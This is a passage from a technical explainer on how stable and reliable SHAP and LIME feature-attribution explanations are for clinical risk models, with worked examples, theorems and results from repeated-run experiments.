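SHAP values are faster to calculate for random forests and gradient boosting, the most common techniques in the health-record papers. Each decision tree in these models sends a patient through a series of tests, such as whether lactate is above 2, until the patient reaches an end point, or leaf, that gives a prediction. To find the tree's output for a coalition, the algorithm follows the patient's branch at each test whose input is in the coalition. If the coalition leaves that input out, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way.

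Doing this separately for every coalition would still take too long. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) presents a way to handle all coalitions in one pass by tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf. The running time then depends on the number of trees, their leaves and their depth, and no longer doubles with each added input.

The resulting software, TreeExplainer, does no sampling, so it gives the same values every time for the same model, case and settings. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work with any model would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise explanations for their kidney disease dataset alone.

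Even exactly calculated SHAP values depend on a reference group. If the user supplies background data, TreeExplainer by default fills in absent inputs from it, and the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. Without background data, it uses the number of training patients in each branch. Two papers that both report using TreeExplainer can therefore have calculated different quantities.

### When inputs are correlated

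Filling in absent inputs from background data can create people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which the person being explained has never married but the filled-in family relationship is "husband". In a hospital, the software might combine our patient's high creatinine with a reference patient's normal estimated kidney function, even though laboratories calculate that estimate from creatinine. The model was not trained on such patients, so its output may be arbitrary. That output still goes into the SHAP values, and LIME's explanations have the same weakness.

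This way of filling in values is called *marginal*, because it ignores what the known inputs imply about the absent ones. The *conditional* alternative uses only values that are plausible given the known inputs, so a patient with high creatinine would get a low estimate of kidney function. Conditional values are hard to estimate when there are many inputs, because few patients in any dataset match on several of them at once. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation practical, which makes the filled-in values marginal.

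Conditional values also have a drawback. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.50 for patients with raised lactate and 0.10 for everyone else. The model takes blood pressure as an input but never uses it. In the data, half the patients have both raised lactate and low blood pressure, and the other half have neither. The base value is 0.30, so for a patient with both, SHAP has 0.20 to divide among the inputs.

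| Treatment of absent inputs | Raised lactate | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The conditional method gives half the credit to blood pressure because low blood pressure is enough to infer raised lactate. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about risk. But it would mislead an auditor checking whether the model uses a patient's ethnicity, since an input the model does not use could still get a long bar.

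*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for explaining the system the model describes. The marginal version is therefore better for the doctor who wants to catch a model relying on patient ID numbers, even though it uses combinations of values that no real patient could have. Without background data, TreeExplainer can have the same problem as the conditional version. The documentation for a similar tool, H2O's *SHAP Local Explanation*, warns that when inputs are correlated, the tool can increase the contribution of an input that had no influence on the prediction.

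### Three charts for one patient

The *waterfall chart* shows the sum step by step. It starts at the bottom with the base value, and each row moves the running total right with a red bar or left with a blue one, until the total reaches the prediction at the top. The largest contributions are nearest the top. By default the chart has at most ten rows and combines the smallest contributions into a single row. The patient's values appear in grey beside the names of the inputs.

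The *force chart* puts the same numbers on a single horizontal line. Red segments show inputs that raise the output from the base value, blue segments show inputs that lower it, and the two colours meet at the prediction. The chart is compact, but by default it names only the inputs whose contribution exceeds 5% of the segments' total length, so the chart for a patient with many small risk factors may be mostly unlabelled.

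The *bar chart* draws each SHAP value from a common zero line, which makes the inputs easy to compare but leaves out the running total from base value to prediction. The software also uses bar charts for global explanations, where each bar shows the average size of an input's SHAP values over many patients, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. A doctor who mistook a global chart for a local one would see only positive bars and might think nothing about this patient lowered the risk.

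### What a reader needs to know

To read any of these charts correctly, a reader needs to know the base value, the reference group and the units, and to understand that the bars do not show causal effects. In the deterioration chart, the model's output for this patient is 50 points above the reference average of 20%, and the rule assigns 22 of those points to the patient's breathing rate of 28. This does not mean that the model would output 48% if the patient breathed normally.

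The units of a SHAP explanation are easy to overlook because they depend on the type of model. With the default settings, SHAP explains a random forest from scikit-learn, a common Python library, in probabilities. It explains XGBoost, a common form of gradient boosting, in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In log-odds, 50% is 0, our base value of 20% is −1.39 and the prediction of 70% is +0.85. A bar of +1 represents a rise in risk from 20% to about 40%, but from 95% only to about 98%. A clinician who reads +1 as one percentage point would mistake the first rise, of about 20 percentage points, for a rise of one.

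The force chart has an option that relabels the axis with probabilities, but the segment lengths stay in log-odds, so segments of equal length still represent different changes in risk. According to the documentation of the R package fastshap on the Quantargo site, the package's approximate values do not add up to the prediction unless the user turns on a correction, and the output value shown on an uncorrected force chart will not make much sense.

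Even a correctly read bar can show a strange pattern in the model. SHAP's *waterfall plot* page explains an XGBoost model's prediction of whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance, and small gains lower it more than having no gains. The page doesn't explain why and recommends a closer look at the data.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tested whether SHAP values can be read as causal effects. They simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every input, and compared those effects with the SHAP values of an XGBoost model. The SHAP values for reporting more bugs were positive, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made renewal less likely. This happened because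 customers who needed the product used it more and so ran into more bugs. Discounts made renewal slightly more likely, but their SHAP values fell as the discount grew, because the sales team gave larger discounts to customers it expected to lose.

Oxygen therapy could produce the same pattern in a hospital. Sicker patients get more oxygen, so SHAP may give it a long bar towards deterioration even where it is helping. In the article's simulation, the SHAP values matched the true effect for one input, the state of the economy, which was unrelated to the others, but few measurements of a sick patient are that independent. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, co-wrote the article.

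## What mathematical analysis says about unstable explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives nearby perturbations more weight. The remark comes without a proof, and the two-factor model from the earlier sections is small enough to test it by hand:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

Our patient has both high creatinine (A) and low blood pressure (B). When each of the four possible copies appeared once, LIME gave creatinine 0.40 and blood pressure 0.30. In practice LIME draws copies at random, so some appear more often than others. Suppose it draws ten copies.

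| Copies drawn | Both problems | High creatinine only | Low blood pressure only | Neither | Creatinine bar | Blood pressure bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Second run | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.327 | 0.331 |

Both runs use the same model, patient, settings and proximity weights (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25). But creatinine ranks first by a clear margin in the first run and is a close second in the other.

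The interaction is responsible. High creatinine adds 0.50 to the risk when blood pressure is low and 0.20 when it is normal, and the bar is an average of these two effects. How much each effect counts depends on how many copies the run has to measure it. LIME measures the 0.50 by comparing copies with both problems to copies with only low blood pressure. The first run has four copies with only low blood pressure, so the 0.50 makes up 77% of the average. The second run has one, and the share falls to 42%. If all four kinds of copy are equally likely, about 7% of ten-copy runs put blood pressure first, mostly because they contain no copies with only low blood pressure.

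Without the interaction, the risk is 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B, which a linear surrogate can match exactly. Any run that includes at least three of the four kinds of copy then gives coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, however uneven the draw. Random sampling therefore makes these explanations vary only when the surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly, and the worse the fit, the larger the noise for a given number of copies. The surrogates in Patel's census experiment typically left more than a third of the random forest's variation unexplained, so random sampling could add considerable noise to their explanations.

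### What more copies can and cannot fix

Ten copies is unrealistically few, since LIME's default is 5,000. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. In the two-factor model, the creatinine bar typically differs from 0.40 by about 0.04 with ten copies, 0.004 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 5,000. The two bars are 0.10 apart, so with 5,000 copies the noise practically never reverses their order. LIME is robust to sampling noise in this case because of the number of copies, not the proximity weights.

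Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that the same rate holds for LIME with binned inputs when the black-box model is linear. With probability at least 1 − η, the gap between the weights LIME computes from n copies and the values they settle towards is at most

constant × √( log(1/η) / n )

The constant grows with the steepness of the model and also depends on the number of inputs. According to the paper, the explanation will not jump from one input to another if LIME uses enough copies. In a test on a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 inputs, LIME was run 20 times with 1,000 copies each, and the weights clustered around the predicted values. Results for a non-linear model of the same data roughly matched the theory. But the proof covers only linear models, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many copies its random forest needs.

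More copies also do not improve a surrogate that has the wrong form. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's error was no lower with 100,000 copies than with 500 on two standard datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of census incomes. The paper traces the remaining error to a constraint that LIME's surrogate violates regardless of the amount of data.

LIME can be made consistent with much less computation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) points out that a user can fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. LIME then uses the same copies every time and returns the same bars. This lets a hospital reproduce exactly the chart that a doctor saw, which is useful for audits, but it doesn't make the chart more accurate. If the fixed seed happens to produce the second draw in the table, every run will put blood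 pressure first, and nobody will see the disagreement that would have revealed the problem. It is better to run LIME with several seeds and compare the results before fixing one.

### Why the list of inputs can change

A chart that shows only some of the inputs can magnify small amounts of noise. Suppose a chart has room for five bars, and the fifth and sixth inputs have true weights of 0.051 and 0.049. If each estimate typically varies by 0.004, the two inputs swap places in more than a third of runs. A doctor could see a bar of about 0.05 for one input in one run and no bar for it in the next, although both estimates had changed by less than a percentage point.

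*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) analyses how this happens when LIME selects inputs with Lasso. The procedure selects inputs one at a time, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the model's output across the random copies. It then adjusts the surrogate and looks for the input most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained. Because the copies are random, a new set can change which input has the strongest correlation. Selecting a different input changes what remains to be explained, so it can also affect later choices.

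By the central limit theorem, the leader's margin over the runner-up varies between draws approximately along a bell curve, whose width shrinks with the square root of n. This gives a formula for the number of copies needed, n′:

n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Z_p is the current margin divided by its typical variation between draws, and Z_α is the value Z_p must reach for the desired confidence, which is 1.645 for 95%. If 1,000 copies give a Z_p of 0.5, reaching 95% confidence takes about 10,800 copies. If they give a Z_p of 0.1, it takes about 270,000.

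When two inputs matter equally, no number of copies is enough to settle their order, so Zhou and colleagues cap the total to stop their algorithm from running indefinitely. The changing order reflects a real tie in the model. A cut-off that falls between the two inputs is misleading, because it gives one a bar and leaves the other out. For tables of numbers, LIME's Python package keeps the ten largest weights by default, which creates the same problem for inputs near tenth place.

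### What binning adds

Removing the interaction removed the noise in the two-factor model, but it doesn't with LIME's default treatment of continuous inputs. As Sokol and Flach point out, drawing a specific number within the chosen range adds a second source of randomness. In the range "breathing rate > 22", one copy may get a rate of 23 and another a rate of 40. If each extra breath per minute adds one percentage point of risk, the model's outputs differ by 17 points, but the surrogate gets the same switch setting for both. It therefore can't fit even a linear model exactly, and the misfit becomes noise. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME repeatedly on a linear model with two active inputs, the results still varied slightly with 10,000 copies.

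Binning also causes jumps that more copies don't remove. Suppose again that each breath adds one point of risk, and that the average breathing rates in the four quartiles are 14, 17, 20 and 26. LIME's bar is the average output inside the patient's range minus the average outside it.

| Patient's range | Average inside | Average outside | Bar for breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 18 | 17 | 20 | −3 points |
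| 18 to 22 | 20 | 19 | +1 point |

The explanation has a bar to the left for a patient breathing 17.9 times a minute and a bar to the right for one breathing 18.1 times, although their predicted risks differ by only a fifth of a point. Because the model is linear, this sensitivity to the input comes entirely from the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that such changes of sign can occur when an input crosses the edge of a range. They also found that changing the number of ranges can leave effectively no explanation. For a linear model with ten inputs, changing from four ranges to five brought every bar close to zero when the case fell in the middle range for each input. The model's average output inside a middle range can equal its average output outside it, so the difference is zero even if the model depends heavily on that input.

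### The kernel-width trade-off

A narrow kernel should make the surrogate more faithful to the model's behaviour near the patient, but fewer of LIME's perturbed copies then have enough weight to affect the fit.

An example with ten switches shows how severe this can be. Under the kernel that *GLIME* (2023) analyses, a width of 0.5 multiplies a copy's weight by about 0.018 for every switch that is off. A typical copy, with five switches off, has a weight of about two billionths. Out of 5,000 random copies, about five have every switch on, and about 49 have a single switch off. Nearly all of LIME's information about the inputs comes from those 49, each with a weight of 0.018. According to *GLIME*, the regression's coefficients therefore settle much more slowly as LIME draws more copies, and the ridge penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data. So the proximity weights, which Ribeiro and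 colleagues expected to protect LIME from sampling noise, can make the noise worse.

The default kernel for tables of numbers is wide enough to avoid this problem, but the explanation is less local as a result.

*OptiLIME* (2020) found that as the kernel widened, repeated explanations agreed more closely on average, but the surrogate's R² fell. It proposes that the user choose a minimum R², after which the software finds the widest kernel that still achieves it. This makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for consistency.

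A moderate kernel width can also distort LIME's weights. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, the output was 10 times the first input minus 10 times the second, so the two inputs mattered equally. With a width of 1, LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second weight vanished. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of the weights.

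The kernel width can make an input's bar disappear from a LIME explanation. Suppose the copies average 19 breaths a minute, and a patient with a rate of 21 falls in the range from 18 to 22, whose midpoint is 20. A narrow kernel pulls the weighted average of the copies towards 21, and a wide one leaves it near 19. In this example, the weighted average is exactly 20 when the kernel width equals the standard deviation of the copies. Copies inside the range then have the same weighted average rate as copies outside it, so the bar disappears. This happens in a version of LIME that measures distance with the original numbers. In the default version, which counts matching ranges, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the kernel width does not affect the bars for a linear model.

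Width also affects how much explanations differ between similar patients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied C-LIME, a variant without bins or a proximity kernel. It draws its copies from a bell curve centred on the patient, so the standard deviation of that curve, σ, takes over the role of the kernel width. They proved that with a very large number of copies

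difference between explanations ≤ ( G / 2σ ) × distance between patients

where G is the steepest slope of the black-box model. Suppose the model's risk never changes by more than 4 percentage points per breath, and two patients are one breath apart. If the copies have a standard deviation of 2 breaths, the slopes in the two explanations can differ by at most 1 point per breath. With a standard deviation of 8, the limit is 0.25.

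C-LIME's explanations are more stable when the area around each patient is larger, because each explanation equals the model's average slope over that area. Two similar patients have overlapping areas, and larger areas overlap more. But a larger area also includes more patients unlike either of them, so the explanation loses local detail as it gains stability.

The bound needs two conditions that many clinical uses of LIME don't meet. It assumes that the model has a maximum slope, but the output of random forests and boosted trees moves in steps. It also assumes unbinned inputs, because binning can separate nearly identical patients, such as those with breathing rates of 17.9 and 18.1. Agarwal and colleagues note that their variant, C-LIME, is provably robust, unlike the binned version. They also calculated how many copies C-LIME needs to approach its long-run answer. The number quadruples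 when the permitted error halves, and it rises when σ is either very small or very large. In their experiments, C-LIME needed far fewer copies than the theory required.

### Sampling noise in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP also varies from run to run when it evaluates only some of the possible coalitions, which it does by default with 12 or more inputs. Covert and Lee estimated SHAP values for one census prediction 250 times and compared them with values from a much larger sample. Almost all the error was variance (differences between runs) rather than bias (a consistent error in one direction). The variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, which gives the same square-root rule as for LIME. They could prove this rate only for a modified version of KernelSHAP, but the original followed it in their experiments and was much less noisy than the modified version.

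As with LIME, the noise in KernelSHAP depends on interactions between inputs. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, so if the inputs' effects add up, any adequate sample of coalitions gives the exact SHAP values.

Covert and Lee suggested *paired sampling*, which reduces the noise by evaluating each coalition together with its opposite. If one copy keeps the patient's creatinine and blood pressure but replaces lactate, the next keeps lactate and replaces the other two. Suppose creatinine and blood pressure have an interaction of 0.30. When a coalition contains both, its opposite contains neither, so the interaction makes the two outputs differ by 0.30. When a coalition contains only one of them, neither output includes the interaction, so it adds nothing to the difference. Two independent effects of 0.15 would produce the same differences, and Shapley's rule also assigns 0.15 to each input.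 Interactions between two inputs therefore add no noise, but interactions among three or more still can.

In tests on four datasets, paired sampling needed about a ninth as many samples on average to reach the same accuracy. The reduction ranged from 2.5-fold on breast cancer data to almost 14-fold on German credit data. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing also benefits the original KernelSHAP.

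Covert and Lee also proposed a rule for when to stop sampling. The software estimates how much each bar would vary between runs and continues until the largest variation is, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest bars. In our deterioration chart, the bars run from −4 to +22, a gap of 26 points, so sampling would stop once no bar's estimated variation exceeded 0.26 points. If the largest variation after 1,000 coalitions were 1.04 points, four times the limit, then by the square-root rule 16,000 coalitions should be enough. The same estimates provide confidence intervals, which would let a chart show when two bars are too close to rank.

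The number of coalitions doubles with each new input, but the number of samples needed can grow more slowly. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), the square-root rule becomes a good guide to KernelSHAP's error once the sample grows in proportion to n log⁴ n, where n is the number of inputs.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the noise disappears once the software has evaluated every coalition. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran the exact method for tree models ten times on the same input and also found zero variance, compared with 0.007 for KernelSHAP.

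### Exact values that still jump

Similar patients can have dissimilar SHAP values even when the values are calculated exactly. Suppose the two-factor model counts creatinine as high above 1.5 mg/dL. Two patients have the same low blood pressure, and their creatinine levels are 1.49 and 1.51 mg/dL. The reference patient has neither low blood pressure nor high creatinine.

| Creatinine | Predicted risk | Creatinine bar | Blood pressure bar |
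|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The bar for blood pressure more than doubles, although both patients have the same blood pressure. The explanation uses no sampling, and it is faithful because the model's output itself jumps at 1.5.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved a limit on such changes. If the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two patients, then

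difference between SHAP explanations ≤ 2 × d^(1/p) × L × distance between patients

where d is the number of inputs and p specifies how one measures distance (p = 2 is ordinary straight-line distance). The proof follows from how SHAP works. Each bar is a weighted average of differences between two model outputs, one with the input and one without it. Moving to a similar patient changes each output by at most L times the distance, so the difference changes by at most twice that. The weights add up to 1, so the same limit applies to the bar. The factor d^(1/p) then combines the bars into one distance.

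With 20 inputs and ordinary distance, the worst-case limit is about nine times L, though real explanations may differ much less. Unlike the limit for C-LIME, it does not depend on a width that users can increase to make explanations steadier. Lowering it requires a smoother model or fewer inputs. When Khan and colleagues retrained a neural network with a constraint that made it smoother, the SHAP explanations of neighbouring points became more alike. The general version of their theorem covers models that are smooth for most but not all pairs of similar patients. It gives only a weak guarantee for a model whose output jumps often, as a deep random forest's can.

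### When stable SHAP values are informative

A doctor who sees a single SHAP chart can't tell whether the model's output changes smoothly around that patient or jumps nearby. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a random forest of 100 trees trained on a public heart disease dataset. It compares one patient with the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP values for age were positive for some and negative for others, even among patients of nearly the same age. The values were computed with TreeExplainer, so sampling noise could not have caused the differences.

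A patient's SHAP values are called *locally stable* if, for every case in a stated region around the patient, each SHAP value stays within a stated tolerance of the patient's own. Since the SHAP values and the base value add up to the prediction, no prediction in that region can differ from the patient's by more than the sum of the tolerances. SHAP values can therefore be stable only where the model's predictions are stable.

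Their main theorem on SHAP is about when an explanation is *informative*, meaning roughly that it rules out some ways the model could behave on other cases. Earlier work by the same group showed that SHAP values alone are not informative if the model can be arbitrarily complex. The 2026 theorem shows that they become informative when accompanied by a region and tolerances, provided the region has a positive probability of containing a patient and the tolerances are small enough. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.70 and the tolerances add up to 0.10. The doctor then knows that the model predicts between 0.60 and 0.80 for every patient in the region.

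The requirement is weak, however, because the tolerances only have to add up to less than the prediction, or to less than 1 minus the prediction. For a prediction of 0.70, a total of 0.65 would qualify, and the doctor would learn only that similar patients have a predicted risk of at least 0.05. The proof also relies only on the limit on the prediction, so it doesn't establish that the doctor can learn from the individual bars why the model predicted 0.70.

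Even stable bars can suggest the wrong conclusion. In a second model of the same data, the SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient's neighbours, suggesting that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when only the patient's age was changed, the predicted risk fell. A change in age can also alter the bars for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the age bars doesn't show. The plot is a reliable guide only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate effects with no interactions. It has also been proved that if each input's bar depends almost entirely on that input within some region, the model is close to additive there.

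Günther and colleagues' *explanation card* puts this information next to the chart. It lists the ranges of age, blood pressure and other measurements that define the region, and plots the SHAP values of the 50 neighbours. Dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies one input and keeps the others fixed. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as roughly the effect of age on the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show this effect. They leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

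## How much LIME explanations vary in repeated-run experiments

Running LIME many times on one case and comparing the charts directly measures its sampling noise. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2021 with a public breast cancer dataset of 569 cases and 30 inputs. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, which correctly classified about 95% of the held-out cases as benign or malignant, and ran LIME 100 times on one patient. Each run drew 1,000 perturbations and listed the top five inputs. Only three inputs appeared consistently, in an order that changed between runs, and the other two places went to different inputs in different runs. A doctor who saw a single chart could not tell which three inputs were the consistent ones.

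Zhou and colleagues measured the variation with the *Jaccard index*, the number of inputs on both of two lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five inputs have an index of 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four inputs and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three. Over 20 runs on one patient, the average index was 0.61 for the top input alone and 1.0 for the top two, so every run picked the same two leading inputs but not always in the same order. An average of 0.61 across the 190 pairs of runs means that one input led in 15 runs and the other in five.

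The amount of variation depended heavily on the model and the data. The table gives the average index over 20 runs of ordinary LIME, again with 1,000 perturbations per run.

| Model and cases explained | Top input | Top five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one breast cancer patient | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Neural network, one breast cancer patient | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Support vector machine, one breast cancer patient | 1.0 | 0.18 |
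| Random forest, 50 breast cancer patients | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent neural network, 50 sepsis patients | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The patient in the first row had a less stable explanation than most. Across 50 patients, the same kind of model reached 0.80, so two lists of five usually shared at least four inputs. For the support vector machine, a model that draws a curved boundary between the two classes, every run listed the same input first. Beyond that, two lists typically shared only one or two of their five inputs.

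The sepsis model used intensive care records, with 25 measurements for each of 24 hours. LIME treated these as 600 separate inputs, and the five-input lists from two runs typically had two or three inputs in common. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because LIME counts temperature at hour 23 and temperature at hour 24 as different inputs, while a doctor would probably read them as the same finding.

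The Python package draws five times as many perturbations by default, so these figures do not apply directly to it. By the square-root rule, the extra perturbations cut the noise by more than half. Zhou and colleagues also selected inputs with Lasso, as the original LIME paper does, and Lasso can be unstable even for a simple model. They tested it on an exactly linear formula in which three independent inputs had weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 random draws, Lasso selected the second and third inputs in the wrong order about 20% of the time.

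### Consistent explanations that miss what matters locally

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) identified three sources of uncertainty in LIME. The first is the random draw of perturbations for a single case, which makes the explanation change from run to run. The second is the choice of settings, such as the number of perturbations and how far they spread. The third is that LIME can make the same model look sensible on one case and arbitrary on another.

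Zhang and colleagues studied the first two using artificial data with eight inputs. A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and within each group three of the inputs determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the top three inputs from each run. These three inputs varied between runs. In three of the groups, LIME mostly chose the inputs that separate the groups instead of the three that determine the label within the group.

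In one of these cases, LIME identified the right three inputs after the spread of the perturbations was reduced to a tenth of its default. Rerunning LIME at the default spread would not have revealed the problem, because most runs made the same mistake.

Their text experiment illustrates the third source. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into electronics and cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which fit the topic, in all 100 runs. For another, the selected words had little to do with either topic. This variation between posts may come from the classifier, and more perturbations would not remove it.

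In the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. They used LIME to explain the forest's output for two defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk. LIME was stable over 50 runs, consistently selecting the same five inputs for both defendants: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. Zhang and colleagues called these explanations trustworthy because they varied little and agreed across the two defendants. That conclusion calls for caution, because their tests on artificial data showed that LIME can repeatedly select inputs that matter across the whole dataset and miss the ones that matter for the individual case.

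### Changing the random seed on images

For images, the software usually shows LIME's weights as a coloured map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran LIME five times on each of 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using a different random seed each time. They divided each photograph into 50 patches and compared the maps by structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The average similarity was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet, two common image classifiers. It was 0.71 and 0.67 for versions of these networks trained to resist small changes in pixels.

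Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the changes affected the maps' accuracy. One test measures how well a map locates the main object in the photograph. When only the seed changed, the error on a single photograph typically varied by about half its average value. Another test adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and records how quickly the classifier recognizes the object. Scores on that test varied by only 6% to 8% for the two ordinary networks.

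Changing the number of patches caused 130 times as much variation in the second test's scores as changing the seed. This comparison understates the seed's effect on individual images because it used scores averaged over the whole dataset, where random errors largely cancel. If the seed moves a single photograph's score by about 0.046, it moves the average over 1,735 photographs by only about 0.001. Averaging lets a researcher comparing methods on thousands of images mostly ignore the seed, but it doesn't help a radiologist looking at one scan.

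### Changing the number of perturbations on texts

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) compared LIME explanations generated with between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbations to one generated with the default 5,000. They did this for each text in three collections, using three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT).

| Texts | Average similarity to the default explanation | Lowest similarity |
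|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations differed more for longer documents, which have more words for LIME to weigh. For the film reviews, small changes in the number of perturbations noticeably changed the explanations when that number was below about 4,000. In all three collections, the differences levelled off as the number rose. Burger and colleagues concluded that LIME is inherently unstable, especially with few perturbations, and that the 500 used in earlier work were too few. However, their figures combine the effect of changing the number of perturbations with the effect of making a new random draw. They did not report how much two explanations would differ if both used 5,000 perturbations.

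A clinical application supports the finding that LIME explanations of text converge. Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, used LIME on a neural network that classifies cancer pathology reports. They asked for the 40 most relevant words and drew 100,000 perturbations, 20 times the default. When they repeated the process on a sample of the reports, the explanations were stable. They gave no stability score, but a list of 40 words is a harder test than a list of five because many words near the bottom have almost equal weights.

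### What the stability scores measure

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two scores in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, each from 0 to 100, for checking how stable LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. The *variables stability index* (VSI) measures how consistently the runs select the same inputs. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of shared inputs by the number each run lists, then averages the results.

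| Run | Inputs listed | Lactate bar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breathing rate, lactate, age | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| 2 | Breathing rate, lactate, blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 3 | Breathing rate, lactate, age | 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

Runs 1 and 3 share all three inputs, and each of the other two pairs of runs shares two. The VSI is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.78, or 78 out of 100. The average Jaccard index for the same runs is 0.67, so scores from different measures are not comparable.

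The *coefficients stability index* (CSI) measures whether an input gets a similar bar each time it appears. Each bar has a confidence interval, and an input's score is the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. For lactate, the intervals from runs 1 and 2 overlap, and so do those from runs 2 and 3, but those from runs 1 and 3 do not, so lactate scores 2/3. If the intervals for breathing rate and age always overlap, those inputs score 1. Blood pressure is left out because it appears only once. The CSI is the average of the three scores, (2/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.89, or 89 out of 100.

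A high CSI does not guarantee that the bars are close together, because noisier runs also have wider intervals. If one run gave lactate 0.10 and another gave it 0.22, each with a margin of 0.08, the intervals would overlap and count as agreement, even though the second bar is more than twice as long as the first.

Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a boosted tree model trained on loan records from Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one reliable customer, listing seven inputs each time. Both indices were high with suitable settings, but when the kernel width and ridge penalty were poorly chosen, the runs gave completely different explanations for the same customer. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a hospital could easily run this check before showing a chart.

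*Kendall's W* measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For m runs that each rank k inputs, it is

W = 12S / [ m² (k³ − k) ]

Each input's total is the sum of its ranks across the runs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Suppose three runs rank breathing rate first, lactate second and age third, and a fourth run swaps the first two. The totals are 5, 7 and 12, and their average is 8, so S is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26 and W is 12 × 26 / (16 × 24) = 0.81.

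The most favourable recent result for LIME uses this measure. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, explaining a network called Inception V3. They ranked the ten patches with the largest average weights and found a mean W of 0.889. With ten runs, this corresponds to an average Spearman's rank correlation of 0.88 between the rankings from two runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the same correlation to score repeated LIME runs on document images. A patch typically moved by one or two places out of ten between runs on the ImageNet photographs.

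This result is compatible with the low similarity that Bansal and colleagues found in 2020, because they compared whole maps, including patches with weights near zero, whereas Lindl and colleagues compared only the order of the ten strongest patches. The two teams also used different networks and divided the photographs differently. Together, the results suggest that LIME is fairly consistent about which parts of a photograph matter most and less consistent about the rest of the map. W also gives equal weight to a swap between first and second place and a swap between ninth and tenth, which is a limitation for short charts.

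Fewer than 100 runs can be enough to check stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) scores an explanation method by how clearly repeated runs separate one input's attribution from another's. LIME's score changed little with the number of runs, except on one dataset, where five runs made the inputs look better separated than they were.

### Drawing more perturbations where needed

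Zhou and colleagues proposed a fix called S-LIME. During each run, it applies the formula from the previous section and draws more perturbations until it can separate the inputs or reaches a limit.

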